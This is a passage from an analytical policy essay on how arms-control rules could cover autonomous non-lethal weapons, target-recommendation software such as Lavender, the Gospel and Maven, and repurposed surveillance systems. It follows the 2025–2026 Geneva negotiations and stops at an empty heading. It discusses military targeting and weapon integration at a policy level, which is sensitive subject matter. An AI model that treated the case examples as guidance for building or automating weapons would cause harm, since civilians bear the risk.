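Suppose a camera on a border tower detects a man crossing a line at night. He may be lost, or he may want to claim asylum. Under the police standard, a guard who sees him should try a shout or a floodlight before using any force. A tear-gas launcher wired to the camera responds the same way to everyone who crosses the line, because someone chose that response in advance.

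Heyns worried that the label "less lethal" would lead officers to stop asking whether they were using too much force. Once an autonomous weapon is installed, people might not ask that question at all.

Human Rights Watch argues that software would struggle to make these judgements, since it can misread tone of voice, facial expressions and intentions. People may also behave differently in front of a machine. Someone who doesn't know how to surrender to a turret may panic, and the software may mistake this for a threat. Police also often avoid force by talking to people, and Human Rights Watch doubts that a weapon could do this as well as a human.

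Some of these claims are predictions about technology, and they look like the weakest part of the case. Software interprets speech and video much better than it did a few years ago, and human officers misread people too, sometimes fatally. A government could reasonably reply that it should judge a machine against its existing officers. Better software would address the objection that machines make mistakes, but not Kiai and Heyns's position that an officer should control the release of force however well a machine might do it.

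Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024) tries to rebut the technical reply with a dilemma. If designers programme a weapon's responses in advance, it cannot keep reassessing a situation as the law requires. If the weapon adapts to small changes in people's behaviour, it becomes unpredictable and escapes meaningful human control. The first objection seems right for a simple sensor and launcher, but the second is less convincing because a system can adapt within limits its users understand. Police officers are also unpredictable, but a court can ask them why they fired.

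Crowds make the police standard even harder for a machine to meet. A demonstration may include people throwing stones, people trying to stop them and people who can't leave. According to the Human Rights Committee, some pushing and shoving does not make an assembly violent, and protesters may wear helmets or gas masks as part of their message. A camera system could easily misclassify either as a sign of violence. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights requires authorities to spare no effort in separating violent people from peaceful ones. Even a perfect classifier could not meet that duty with tear gas, because the wind carries the gas to peaceful people nearby.

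The most defensible use would be a fixed installation around a place that nobody enters by accident, with a clear warning before it releases any gas. In 2014, Heyns described a similar system that the German company VDI Technologiezentrum had developed, which releases tear gas if an intruder ignores a warning and goes further into a restricted area. The warning arguably gives the intruder a choice, but a deaf person may not hear it, and a firefighter may have good reason to ignore it.

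### How autonomous the real systems are

VDI's system is the clearest example of autonomous non-lethal force against people, because it releases the gas in response to what an intruder does, without waiting for a guard. Heyns reported that the company had developed the system, but not that anyone had installed it. As far as public accounts show, a human chooses the target and decides whether to use force in the better-known systems.

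In 2022 Israel's army placed turrets over a checkpoint in Hebron and over the Al-Arub refugee camp, both in the occupied West Bank. They can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022) reports that software tracks people, and a soldier in a guard tower selects a target and presses a button. The system fires only after it has calculated factors such as wind, distance and speed. Because the soldier decides whether to fire at that person, the turrets belong in the human-approved or remote-controlled row of the earlier table, although the software does much of the aiming and sets the exact moment of the shot.

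The OECD's *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint* (2022), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says that the Hebron turret tracks and fires at targets autonomously. But the chief executive of Smart Shooter, the turret's maker, said that a human always chooses the target. The company has an interest in saying so, but reporters described soldiers firing the turret by remote control, which supports the claim.

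The turrets also show that war and policing can be hard to separate. Soldiers operate them in occupied territory, where the CCW applies, but use them to control crowds, which is police work. One state could argue that a CCW rule covers the turrets, and another that only human rights law governs this use.

Axon, the American maker of the Taser, announced in June 2022 that it would develop a Taser-armed drone to stop school shootings. A teacher would press a panic button, and a trained pilot would remotely fly the drone out of its box on the school ceiling, according to Fortune (2022). It would carry up to four Taser darts. Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) reports that nine of the 13 members of Axon's AI ethics board then resigned. The board had considered an earlier version for police, meant to replace an officer's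 gun in some encounters, and had voted 8 to 4 against even a limited trial. Its members feared misuse, escalation and disproportionate harm to overpoliced communities. The new plan also relied on constant live surveillance, which Axon had not previously proposed to the board. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the programme and called the drone "an idea, not a product", in a statement that Government Fleet quoted.

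Four years later another company, Mithril Defense of Texas, put a similar idea into schools, with drones that carry pepper spray, sirens and strobe lights. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026) reported that schools in Colorado, Florida and Georgia would be the first to have them. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Some schools installing pepper-spraying drones to help stop active school shooters* (2026) counted at least nine schools in July. Florida was the first state to fund and test such a programme, according to LaGrone (2026), in *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus*. These drones are also remote-controlled, by pilots in Austin who fly them through school corridors at up to 80 kilometres an hour. The company aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds, according to Roebuck (2026), in *Could drones stop a school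 shooter?*

In the newest case, thousands of anti-government demonstrators clashed with police in Tirana, Albania, on 28 November 2026, and social media footage showed drones carrying tear gas overhead, according to Oslobođenje's *Sukobi u Tirani na Dan nezavisnosti* (2026). УНН's *В Албании силовики применили дроны для сбрасывания гранат со слезоточивым газом* (2026) reported that security forces had probably used the drones to drop gas grenades into the crowd, and that 61 people were hurt. That figure covers all injuries at the protests, not just any caused by drones. Gazeta Shqip's *Teknologji izraelite për hedhjen e gazit lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve?* published a photograph of equipment from a drone that had come down, and linked the equipment's label to an Israeli company that makes tear-gas dispensers.

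The footage from Tirana doesn't show that the drones were autonomous, because a pilot with a camera and a radio link can drop grenades on a crowd. A rule on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered these drones. Rules meant to address police gassing crowds from the air would need to cover remote-controlled weapons too. In 2014, Heyns asked whether the law should accept remote-controlled weapons as readily in policing as in war. He pointed out that an unmanned system generally can't arrest anyone, so its operator has fewer alternatives to force.

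### Whether rules should cover autonomous non-lethal weapons

Supporters of non-lethal weapons have a strong starting point, since the UN's principles encourage governments to give police alternatives to guns. Smith compared Axon's drone to a sprinkler system, which limits a disaster until firefighters arrive (quoted in The Markup, 2023). Israel's army said its turrets keep soldiers out of danger and let them aim at less sensitive parts of the body. If half of the recorded deaths from impact projectiles involve the head and neck, a turret that reliably hit people in the thigh could save lives. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper who works on military technology at a Washington think tank, also thought automated systems could reduce violence, because they aim better and have no emotions.

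But non-lethal weapons save lives only where they replace something more dangerous. In a school shooting, the drone replaces several minutes of waiting for armed police. In Al-Arub, residents said that the turrets fired without warning and had repeatedly covered the camp in gas. During the 2020 protests in Portland, Oregon, police used chemical munitions more than 20 times on some nights, according to *Health issues and healthcare utilization among adults who reported exposure*. Officers would be very unlikely to have fired live ammunition 20 times instead. Much of this force probably replaced milder force, or none.

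Autonomy could make that problem worse. A force that uses tear gas today must send officers, who get tired and sometimes refuse. With an autonomous launcher, it could gas a street every night and pay only for the canisters. Even the threat could keep people from protesting, as Human Rights Watch warns. There is little direct evidence for this because hardly anyone has used such a launcher, but the argument requires only that governments use force more when it is easier.

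A ban on autonomous firing would still let police use tear gas, Tasers and rubber bullets, and deliver them by drone or turret, as long as a human decided on each use. This weakens the objection that a ban would take away an alternative to live ammunition. Mithril's pilots are several states away from some of the schools they protect, and the company still thinks their drones can reach an attacker in seconds. A government might one day show that a radio link is too slow or too easy to jam for some emergency, but none of the systems in Hebron, Tirana or the American schools depends on that claim.

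Police already answer to national courts and to human rights law, which are more demanding than anything states are likely to agree in Geneva. Opponents of new rules can also use this as an argument, and it is a good reason not to copy military rules into policing. But police law usually examines what an officer knew and believed when using force. When a launcher has fired by itself, no officer made that decision at that moment, and investigators must trace it back to whoever chose the settings, perhaps years earlier. Amnesty International consider this a reason to keep autonomous weapons out of policing altogether. They add that a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be almost enough to achieve this, since police rarely use weapons against anything else.

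Some supporters of coverage worry more that non-lethal systems will later be given lethal weapons. The Shadowhawk, a drone that Heyns described in 2014, could carry an electric-shock weapon, a grenade launcher or a shotgun. Scharre said that without international norms, automated systems like the turrets would eventually use deadly force. When the Hebron trial began, an army spokesman said that it did not include remote control of live gunfire, according to Vice. That limit was a policy that the army could change without foreign approval.

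## Surveillance and target-recommendation systems

In Hebron, a soldier fired the turrets after software had found and tracked the people in view. In a larger war, software can do this work far from any weapon, searching phone records and satellite images to give officers a list of people or buildings to attack. The Geneva characterization excludes most of this software, which makes negotiation easier, but the list may do more to determine who is killed than anything that happens after an officer accepts it.

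### Watching, recommending and cueing

Three arrangements are easy to confuse because they can share the same cameras and much of the same code.

| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | What a human does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor that only watches | Light, heat, sound or radio signals | Pictures, tracks, alerts that something is moving | Looks, and works out what it means |
| Decision-support system | Sensor data, plus records such as phone logs and maps | A candidate target, often with a score, a location or a suggested weapon | Accepts, refuses or investigates, then orders any strike separately |
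| Sensor that cues a weapon automatically | Radar or camera data on an object | Position and speed, sent straight to the weapon | Nothing, or stops the weapon in time |

A border camera that draws a box around every moving person is a surveillance system. Its software identifies people but does not recommend anyone for attack, whereas a decision-support system does. Sari describes decision-support systems as producing assessments, predictions and recommendations that inform people's decisions without applying force themselves. The difference between surveillance and recommendation is small. A map of every vehicle an army has detected is surveillance, but if the software sorts the vehicles by military value, officers may treat the first ten as a target list even if they are not labelled as targets.

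The word "cue" causes trouble because soldiers use it in two ways. A radar can cue an operator by showing him where to look, and he then decides whether to fire. It can also cue a gun, which turns and fires without anyone's approval. The Phalanx has its radar and gun on one mount, but an anti-drone battery might have its radar on a hill several kilometres from the gun. Either way, the person in charge has the same few seconds to intervene.

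### What "functionally integrated" was supposed to settle

If a weapon system can consist of separate parts, negotiators need a way to tell which parts belong to it. Otherwise, a satellite might count as part of every weapon whose crew used a map made from its images.

In September 2025 the draft text of the GGE on LAWS described "an integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components", as quoted in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. This could be read to mean a single machine that houses both the sensor and the warhead. By December the wording was "functionally integrated combination", a change that Acheson (2026) reported in January in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. Under the new wording, parts belong together because of what they do jointly, even if they are in different places.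 Mexico called the phrase crucial for that reason.

The June 2026 draft moved the phrase "functionally integrated", so that the definition read "a combination of one or more weapons and functionally integrated technological components". On a strict reading, only the components now had to be integrated with each other. Russia wanted the phrase back in front of "combination". According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the morning of 31 August, the Russian delegate said the definition had to cover systems whose attack elements and targeting or command elements are separate units. Russia asked for this broad definition although it wants no new restrictions on these weapons.

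At the same meeting, the United States proposed replacing "functionally integrated" with a reference to components "whose integrated functions enable the system to identify, select, and engage a target". Its delegate said it was important that the functions be integrated, not that the integration be functional rather than formal. The new wording would also make clear that the system as a whole, not any single component, performs the three functions. Image-recognition software would therefore not count as an autonomous weapon merely because it identifies tanks.

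South Korea read the American proposal as a clarification and supported it. Australia's delegate understood that the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that provide information to an autonomous weapon, and was open to changes that would make this clearer, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon. The chair then replaced the disputed words with "that operate together", which he thought conveyed the same meaning. The next day, a delegate agreed that this might be a simpler way to say "functionally integrated", and the adopted report uses "operating together".

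The phrase matters less than the effort spent on it suggests, because it only determines which components belong to a system. To meet the definition, the system must still identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operating it. A camera linked to no weapon is excluded because it is not part of a weapon system. A decision-support system whose output goes to an officer is excluded because a human intervenes, however closely its computer is connected to the aircraft that drops the bomb. France gave the same reading on 31 August. A radar that cues a gun automatically is covered, together with the gun.

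The integration wording matters most for software that supplies targets to a weapon that is already autonomous. For example, a headquarters computer might list 500 vehicles on Monday, and a drone loaded with their descriptions might hunt them on Wednesday with no operator. The drone is covered, but whether the headquarters software is part of the same system depends on whether two machines can operate together two days apart. If it is, the report's measures against bias in data and models apply to the software that wrote the list; otherwise, they may apply only to the drone. Australia's remark suggests that the software is outside the system, but that is only one delegation's understanding. According to the United Nations transcript, none of the understandings that the chair read into the record on 4 September concerned decision support.

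The same list raises a problem with the exclusion for attacks in which people determine the specific target and the timing. A commander who signs a list of 500 vehicles and sets a time for the attack could claim to have determined both a specific group of targets and the timing. The chair's statement that the personnel must determine the group themselves seems to rule out signing a machine's list unread, but paragraph 25 contains no test of how much reading is enough.

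### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's army has been fairly open about the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets. In a November 2023 statement on its website, the army described automatic tools that produce targets quickly, and said the aim was for the machine's recommendation to match an identification made by a person. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet earlier that year that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that in the war of May 2021 a machine produced 100 a day, half of which the army attacked.

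Lavender, which scores people, is more disputed. The main account comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for an investigation published by +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. All six had served in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, and all spoke anonymously. They said Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Engineers gave it examples of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and it searched for people with similar features, such as membership of a messaging group with a known militant or frequent changes of phone. It gave each person a score from 1 to 100, and commanders chose the score above which someone counted as a suspected militant.

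The officers said the list had about 37,000 names at its peak. The army began to rely on Lavender widely about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent were correct. One officer said he spent around 20 seconds on each low-ranking suspect before approving an attack, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Another tool, Where's Daddy?, tracked people on the list and sent an alert when they entered their family homes, where the air force often bombed them. In the terms used above, Where's Daddy? was a watching system that became deadly because of the list it used.

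The army rejected much of this in a statement that the Guardian published in full. It denied using an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives whom the army may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine independently whether each target meets the legal conditions.

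Both sides therefore accept that a database called Lavender exists and that analysts used it in their work on members of armed groups. They disagree about how officers treated its output. In its reply, the army mostly described what its directives require and what the tool is for. The officers described practice in the first weeks of a war, when they could easily have started using the database as a target list without any change to the directives. Their accounts are detailed and broadly agree with each other, which makes them somewhat more credible, but no outside investigator has seen the logs that would show how long people looked at each name.

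The 90 percent figure deserves more caution than it usually gets. It comes from the officers' description of an internal check, and nobody has published how staff drew the sample or what they counted as an error. If they marked a name as correct whenever the man had some tie to Hamas, they might have counted a municipal clerk as a correct identification. Even if the figure is accurate, a list of that length would contain thousands of wrong names.

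As the officers described it, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. A person approved each attack and a pilot or drone operator carried it out, so the system would not have met the September characterization even if the approver spent only 20 seconds on each name.

### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The US military started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video with software, because its analysts could no longer keep up with the footage. The Maven Smart System, built largely by the data company Palantir, now combines satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and intelligence reports on one map. The software marks possible targets. A user can open a mark, view the source material, nominate the object as a target and send the nomination to the people who choose a weapon.

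In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that the software had helped narrow down targets for that month's American strikes in Iraq and Syria, which hit more than 85 targets. She said a human checked every step that involved AI. She also said Central Command had tried software that recommended the order of attack and the best weapon for each target, but it often did worse than people. This admission makes her account more believable, since an official who only wanted to advertise the system would have left it out.

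The appeal of such software is speed and a smaller staff. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco followed the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps as it worked with Maven. The corps found that about 20 people could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It aimed to make 1,000 good decisions about targets in an hour, including decisions to reject them. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per target. The hourly figure is a goal tested in exercises, not a record of combat, but 72 seconds is not far from the times reported in Gaza.

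The United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, and Central Command said that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg reported on 5 March that the US military was relying on AI as a key tool to speed up its operations. According to the Washington Post, Maven had proposed hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of priority. The newspaper also said that Maven included Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed in a video statement on 11 March that his forces were using advanced AI tools to sift data in seconds, and said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when.

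Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon at the time because it refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Neither limit covered software that helps people choose targets abroad. So although Anthropic was prepared to lose government business over autonomous weapons, its limit on them had roughly the same scope as the Geneva text.

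Officials have confirmed that AI sped up the work in Iran, but they did not say which targets came from software, how many of its proposals people refused or how long those decisions took. Those gaps matter when people blame AI for a particular strike. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) states that reports have linked American use of military AI in Iran, and Israeli use in Gaza, to serious harm to civilians. The best-known strike on civilians in Iran hit a girls' school in Minab on the first day, and Iranian officials said more than 150 people died. In March the New York Times reported that a preliminary US inquiry had attributed the strike to outdated data, which still showed the school as part of the naval base next door. The early accounts did not establish whether any AI system had proposed the school as a target.

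Target lists can contain errors without AI too. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA, working partly from old maps, thought the building was a Yugoslav arms agency. The pilots hit the building they were aiming at, so the error was in the target selection. A rule limited to AI would not have applied to Belgrade and might not have applied to Minab, but a duty to check how old the information is would apply to both. AI still increases the scale of the problem, because a system that helps produce 1,000 targets in a day can repeat the same mistake across a country before anyone notices.

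### When the list fixes who is struck

The argument for bringing recommendation software under the rules starts from how armies select targets. Sari argues that they narrow a large pool of candidates in stages, and that an autonomous weapon usually performs only a late stage, such as matching an object to a profile, after people and other systems have carried out the earlier ones.

According to the officers, Lavender narrowed Gaza's population of 2.3 million to about 37,000 people, or under 2 percent. The 20-second check then removed the women and perhaps a few others. The software did nearly all of the narrowing, and the person who approved the attack chose from those who were left. A treaty that guaranteed a final human decision would have changed very little for a man whom Lavender had wrongly scored at 90.

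This argument has some support in Geneva, though mostly by implication. Cameroon told the GGE that human control or judgement must remain when a decision on force is delegated "wholly or partly" to a machine, and a decision based on a machine's list is surely delegated in part. But few states asked for the characterization itself to cover target-recommendation systems. Sri Lanka and Panama opposed any narrowing of it. The ICRC (2026), which wants the text to capture "all systems of concern", called the existing paragraph workable and principled, and its own drafting proposal on 31 August concerned groups of targets. Stop Killer Robots cites Gaza and Iran as reasons for public alarm about military AI in general, but the new law it asks for is on autonomous weapons. A treaty built on the September text would not have applied to the systems in either case.

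How far a target list determines the outcome depends on what people do with it. If analysts spend a day investigating each name and reject half, the software is more like a good index than a decision-maker. The share of recommendations that people reject would be useful evidence, but neither Israel nor the United States publishes it. A low share could mean either that the software is accurate or that nobody is checking its recommendations.

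### Why many states want such software left out

Recommendation software harms nobody until a person acts on it. For Sari, this separates it from an autonomous weapon, which is subject to the law on weapons because it applies force directly. The British delegate similarly said in August that humans, not systems, exercise judgement and bear legal responsibility. With a decision-support system, there is always a person to whom the law applies, and an officer who approves an unlawful attack can't excuse himself by citing the system's recommendation.

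An artillery observer doesn't fire anything either, but an army's rules for artillery would be poor if they left out what the observer must check. This comparison answers part of the objection by showing that the law should govern recommendations, but it doesn't show that the system making them is a weapon. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, may make it unnecessary to settle that question, because it requires its parties to review any new "means or method of warfare" as well as any new weapon. Some lawyers argue that targeting software is a means or method of warfare. But neither Israel nor the United States has joined the protocol, which greatly limits this approach. Turkey, which hasn't joined either, put on record in September that each state would conduct the legal reviews mentioned in the GGE's report according to its own obligations.

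A more serious problem is that the rules could cover too much. Military headquarters use many kinds of software to inform decisions about force, including weather forecasts, translation, fuel tables and maps. If "decision support" means anything that helps an officer decide, the rules would cover nearly all military data analysis, and governments would reject or ignore them. Supporters can narrow the category to software that recommends a particular person, object or place for attack. This would exclude weather and translation software but still cover Lavender, the Gospel and Maven's target nominations.

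This narrower category would still miss some systems used to recommend targets. An intelligence agency could score people as "persons of interest" and leave a different office to treat the highest scores as targets. An officer could also ask a general-purpose language model which buildings in a district are most likely to be command posts. The model would serve as a target-recommendation system only for that answer, so no inspector could have listed it beforehand.

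Compliance with rules on targeting software would be hard to check. An army can copy the software in minutes and alter it overnight, and satellites can't photograph it. The databases it uses are among a military's most closely guarded secrets. Even an inspector with full access to the code could not tell whether officers read the files or approved targets without reading them. Much of this also applies to autonomous weapons, since their hardware often doesn't reveal how people use them. A state that rejects rules on targeting software for this reason should explain why it would accept them on autonomous weapons.

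Targeting software may be easier to investigate after the fact than a drone that chooses its own target, which often destroys its computer when it hits. A system like Maven can record who opened which file, for how long and what they approved. Such a record would do much to settle the dispute over the 20 seconds reportedly spent reviewing each Lavender target. But the state under suspicion holds the record, so a duty to keep logs would help national courts and military investigators much more than it would help other governments.

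### Regulating the step between recommendation and strike

Because these objections are mostly about the software, one proposal is to regulate only the steps between its recommendation and a strike. An army could use any tool to find potential targets, but people would have to carry out defined checks before it attacked one, whether the suggestion came from a machine, an informer or an old map.

IHL already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it leaves open what that means for an officer looking at a score. Sari divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law permits an attack on such a target, and confirming that this is the particular person or object in question. He worked these out for autonomous weapons, but they also fit a machine-made list well. Checking that a target is male does not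 complete any of them. For a man on Lavender's list, somebody would have to obtain the material behind the score, ask whether the phone was really his, decide whether he was a fighter or, say, a civil defence worker, and confirm that he was the man in the house.

A rule of this kind could require the approving officer to see the underlying evidence as well as the score, and to confirm that evidence from a source the software had not used. It could also require the system to show the age of its data, and the army to record each approval and refusal. Armies already do some of this. The Israeli army says its directives require an independent examination of each target, so it would have difficulty objecting to a rule that required the same.

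States could include a narrow version in an instrument on autonomous weapons, requiring any target list such a weapon uses to meet these standards. That would cover the case in which a computer produces a list on Monday and a drone attacks from it on Wednesday. It would not cover the strikes involving Lavender or Maven, because people approved them. A wider version would apply to every attack that relies on a machine's recommendation. It probably needs another forum, since the GGE's mandate is limited to lethal autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly opened a separate discussion of military AI in 2024. A political declaration that the United States launched in 2023 expressly covers decision-support systems, but it is voluntary and contains little on individual strikes.

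The obvious weakness is that people can record a check without properly doing it. A commander who wants 1,000 decisions an hour will get them, but experiments on rushed review give little reason to think that each target will be properly checked. The rule would also have to limit the pace, perhaps by capping how many targets one person may approve in a shift. Armies would resist that more than anything else in the proposal, because they bought the software for speed. Still, regulating this step seems the better approach, because it would deal with the harm described in Gaza without requiring anyone to decide whether a database is a weapon. It would also have applied in Belgrade.

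### Surveillance that never leads to a strike

A camera network can do harm without any weapon. People who know that the police can identify every face in a crowd may stay away from a demonstration, and a government can use the recordings to arrest those who came or dismiss them from their jobs. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2020 that facial recognition can violate the privacy of people at an assembly even though they are in public.

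Arms control is a poor tool for that problem. Most of this surveillance takes place in peacetime, when the CCW does not apply, and uses much the same equipment as shops and airports. A rule covering only systems linked to weapons would also not address the harm, because police can make a list of protesters without a weapon. Useful limits would cover who may collect the data, how long they may keep it and whether a court must approve a search. These limits belong in privacy and policing law, under which a person who has been watched can at least bring a case.

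That law usually does not cover armies, however. Data-protection rules commonly exempt national security, and residents of occupied territory have little say over what an occupying army records about them. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, its scores used data from years of ordinary monitoring in Gaza, and no privacy regulator or arms-control body had authority over the step that turned that data into scores.

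## Repurposing a system or combining it with a weapon

A border tower built with a thermal camera and software for telling people from deer could end up firing tear gas with most of its original parts. People can repurpose a system in four ways: put it to a new use as it is, change what it carries, change its software, or connect it to something else. Only some of these changes are visible from the outside, so a rule that covers one may miss the rest.

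### Four routes

Some equipment is repurposed without being modified. In Ukraine, soldiers on both sides have used ordinary camera drones from the Chinese company DJI to find targets and correct artillery fire. DJI sells the same models to wedding photographers and surveyors. Inspecting a drone would not show which use it was put to, because the only difference is who watches the video and how they act on it. Weapons can also be repurposed without modification. An army might buy an autonomous munition to hunt warships on the open sea and later launch it near a harbour full of ferries, with the same target profile and warhead.

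A new payload is easier to spot, but people sometimes notice it too late. Until 2016 Islamic State used small drones in Iraq mainly to carry cameras. That October, Kurdish fighters shot one down near Mosul and assumed it was another camera drone. It exploded while they were taking it apart and killed two of them. Within months the group was dropping small munitions from commercial drones over the city. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, said in 2017 that about 70 drones had been in the air on one day and that the Iraqi advance had nearly stopped. Pilots chose the targets, so a rule on autonomous weapons would not have covered these drones.

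Software can change what a drone does without changing how it looks. In July 2025 Auterion, a drone software company, said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. Each kit is a small computer for a drone that a pilot would otherwise steer all the way. The pilot picks a target, and the software flies the last stretch, up to about a kilometre, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Since a person still selects the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon. But with different software, a computer that can track a moving vehicle could probably also select one. Replacing a target profile is an even smaller change, and a munition whose profile describes lorries instead of tanks will attack civilian lorries too.

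The last route is to connect a system to a weapon over a network. Ukraine has put nearly 10,000 microphones on poles around the country to listen for attack drones, in a system called Sky Fortress. General James Hecker, who then commanded US air forces in Europe, said in 2024 that each sensor cost about $400 to $500. The network works out a drone's path and sends it to mobile teams, who shoot at the drone. The microphones are not weapons, and people fire the guns. If Ukraine connected the network to guns that fire by themselves, the microphones and guns together could meet the Geneva characterization without any change to the microphones.

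Companies already sell software that could make such connections at a border. US Customs and Border Protection uses towers from Anduril, an American defence company, that distinguish people from vehicles and animals. The towers run on Lattice, software that Anduril also sells to armed forces to link sensors with interceptors and armed drones. Nothing suggests that anyone has linked the border towers to a weapon.

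### The tower in five stages

A rule on autonomous weapons could cover the tower because it has found and hurt people by itself (an effect test), because somebody built it to do so (a purpose test) or because it is able to do so (a capability test). The last column of the table shows the result under the GGE's September 2026 text, which adds the lethality condition. The results in that column are for a border that has become a front line, since the text would not apply in peacetime.

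| Stage | Effect test | Purpose test | Capability test | Geneva text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and classifier | No | No | No | No |
| Loudspeaker added | No | No | Only if the sound can injure and software controls it | No |
| Tear-gas launcher added, which a guard fires remotely | No | No | Disputed | Doubtful |
| Software fires the launcher | Once it has hurt someone | Yes for the border force, no for the tower's maker | Yes | Only if the gas could kill |
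| Gun replaces the launcher | Once it has hurt someone | Yes for the border force, no for the tower's maker | Yes | Yes |

On a parts list, "loudspeaker" could describe a harmless device that tells people to turn back or a sound cannon. In 2021 Greek police on the Turkish border began using a sound cannon, mounted on an armoured vehicle, that could be as loud as a jet engine. If software on the tower could aim such a device at whoever the camera found, the capability test would already cover the tower at the second stage.

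At the third stage a guard watches the screen and presses a button, so nobody has built a machine to hurt people by itself. The capability test is harder to apply. The classifier already finds people, and the launcher already turns and fires on an electronic command from the guard's desk, so the system lacks only an instruction that connects the two.

An engineer could add that instruction overnight, perhaps because the border force was short of guards, without visibly changing the tower. The instruction turns the tower into an autonomous weapon, yet the effect test does not cover it until somebody is hurt. The purpose test covers it only if the border force's intention counts, because the tower's maker designed it for surveillance and the launcher's maker designed the launcher for guards to fire. The border force can also say that the tower's main purpose is still to watch the border, which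 would be true on most nights.

Adding the gun makes the tower far more dangerous but no more autonomous, because the same software still selects the targets. Because of its lethality condition, the Geneva text may not cover the tower until the gun is added. By then, the border force will have been letting software decide on the use of force for months or years.

The border force could also leave the tower unarmed and link it by radio to a gun on a hill two kilometres away. The capability test would then have to cover the tower and gun as one system, which the Geneva text allows.

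### What counts as capable

On 4 September 2026, the GGE's chair settled the choice between the tests, as far as a chair can, by stating for the record that coverage depends on a system's capability and not on its design purpose or primary function. According to the United Nations transcript, he then asked for comments. Only Turkey spoke, and its delegate said she was not going to talk about paragraph 25. Silence late on the last day is weaker than agreement, but a state that now argues for a purpose test will have to explain why it did not object.

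The main strength of the capability test is that renaming a system does not change the result, even if a border force calls its tower a deterrence mast. Engineers can examine what the equipment does, so nobody needs a company's internal documents to prove what its designers intended. The test also works for second-hand equipment and for armed groups, which often assemble weapons from parts that others designed for peaceful uses.

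A weakness of defining systems by their capability is that capability often depends on settings. The South Korean company DoDAAM makes a gun turret, the Super aEgis II, that can find and track people over several kilometres and order them through a loudspeaker to turn back. The company told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire by itself, but that customers had asked for safeguards because they feared the gun might make a mistake. An operator now has to enter a password and then permit the shot. If the turret still counts as capable of engaging a target without human intervention, a customer that has deliberately kept a person in charge falls under the same measures as one that hasn't. If it doesn't, an owner could leave the category by changing a setting before an inspection and change it back afterwards.

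A sensible rule would consider how much work it would take to make the equipment fire automatically. A function that is already installed behind a password should count, since the owner can use it at any time, but one that needs a part the owner doesn't have should not. Functions that need an update are harder to judge, because the update may already be finished or may need years of development.

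American firearms law, which has dealt with a similar problem for decades, defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires automatically, is designed to do so, or "can be readily restored" to do so. In a 1973 case, a court accepted that a gun met this definition even though restoring it would take about eight hours in a well-equipped machine shop. The comparison is imperfect because a restorable gun was once a machine gun, while the tower has never fired by itself. But it shows that a rule can cover weapons that could readily be made to fire automatically without covering every piece of metal that could be made into a gun. On this approach, the third-stage tower would probably count, but a shop's security camera would not.

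A lot of civilian equipment can already do some of what an autonomous weapon does. A consumer drone that films a cyclist, for example, can identify a person and follow them. This makes India's concern about civilian research understandable. The adopted text addresses that concern fairly well for standalone equipment, because a system must include at least one weapon to be covered, and the drone as sold has none.

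The answer is less convincing for networks. On EJIL: Talk!, Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the older wording about functional integration would have excluded the station. Parts that merely operate together can be much more loosely connected. In a large network, the sensor that finds the target, the computer that checks it and the weapon that fires may differ from one attack to the next, so nobody can list the parts of the system in advance. Read literally, "capable" could even cover a sensor that has never contributed to an attack but might. Sari doesn't think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but it would be strange for a radar's legal status to change whenever an army connects another gun.

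Capability is also a poor way to separate weapons that attack people from weapons that attack objects. Almost any autonomous weapon with a camera could attack people if someone gave it a different target profile, so a ban on everything capable of targeting people would ban most autonomous weapons. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC proposed prohibiting systems "designed or used in such a manner to be triggered by" the presence of people. Under that wording, an anti-tank munition would remain lawful until an army used it with a profile of a person. Because the wording covers both a weapon's purpose and its actual use, it would deal with repurposing more precisely than a capability test could. But other states could often prove the forbidden use only after an attack, and the ICRC warns that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

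### When a change needs a new legal review

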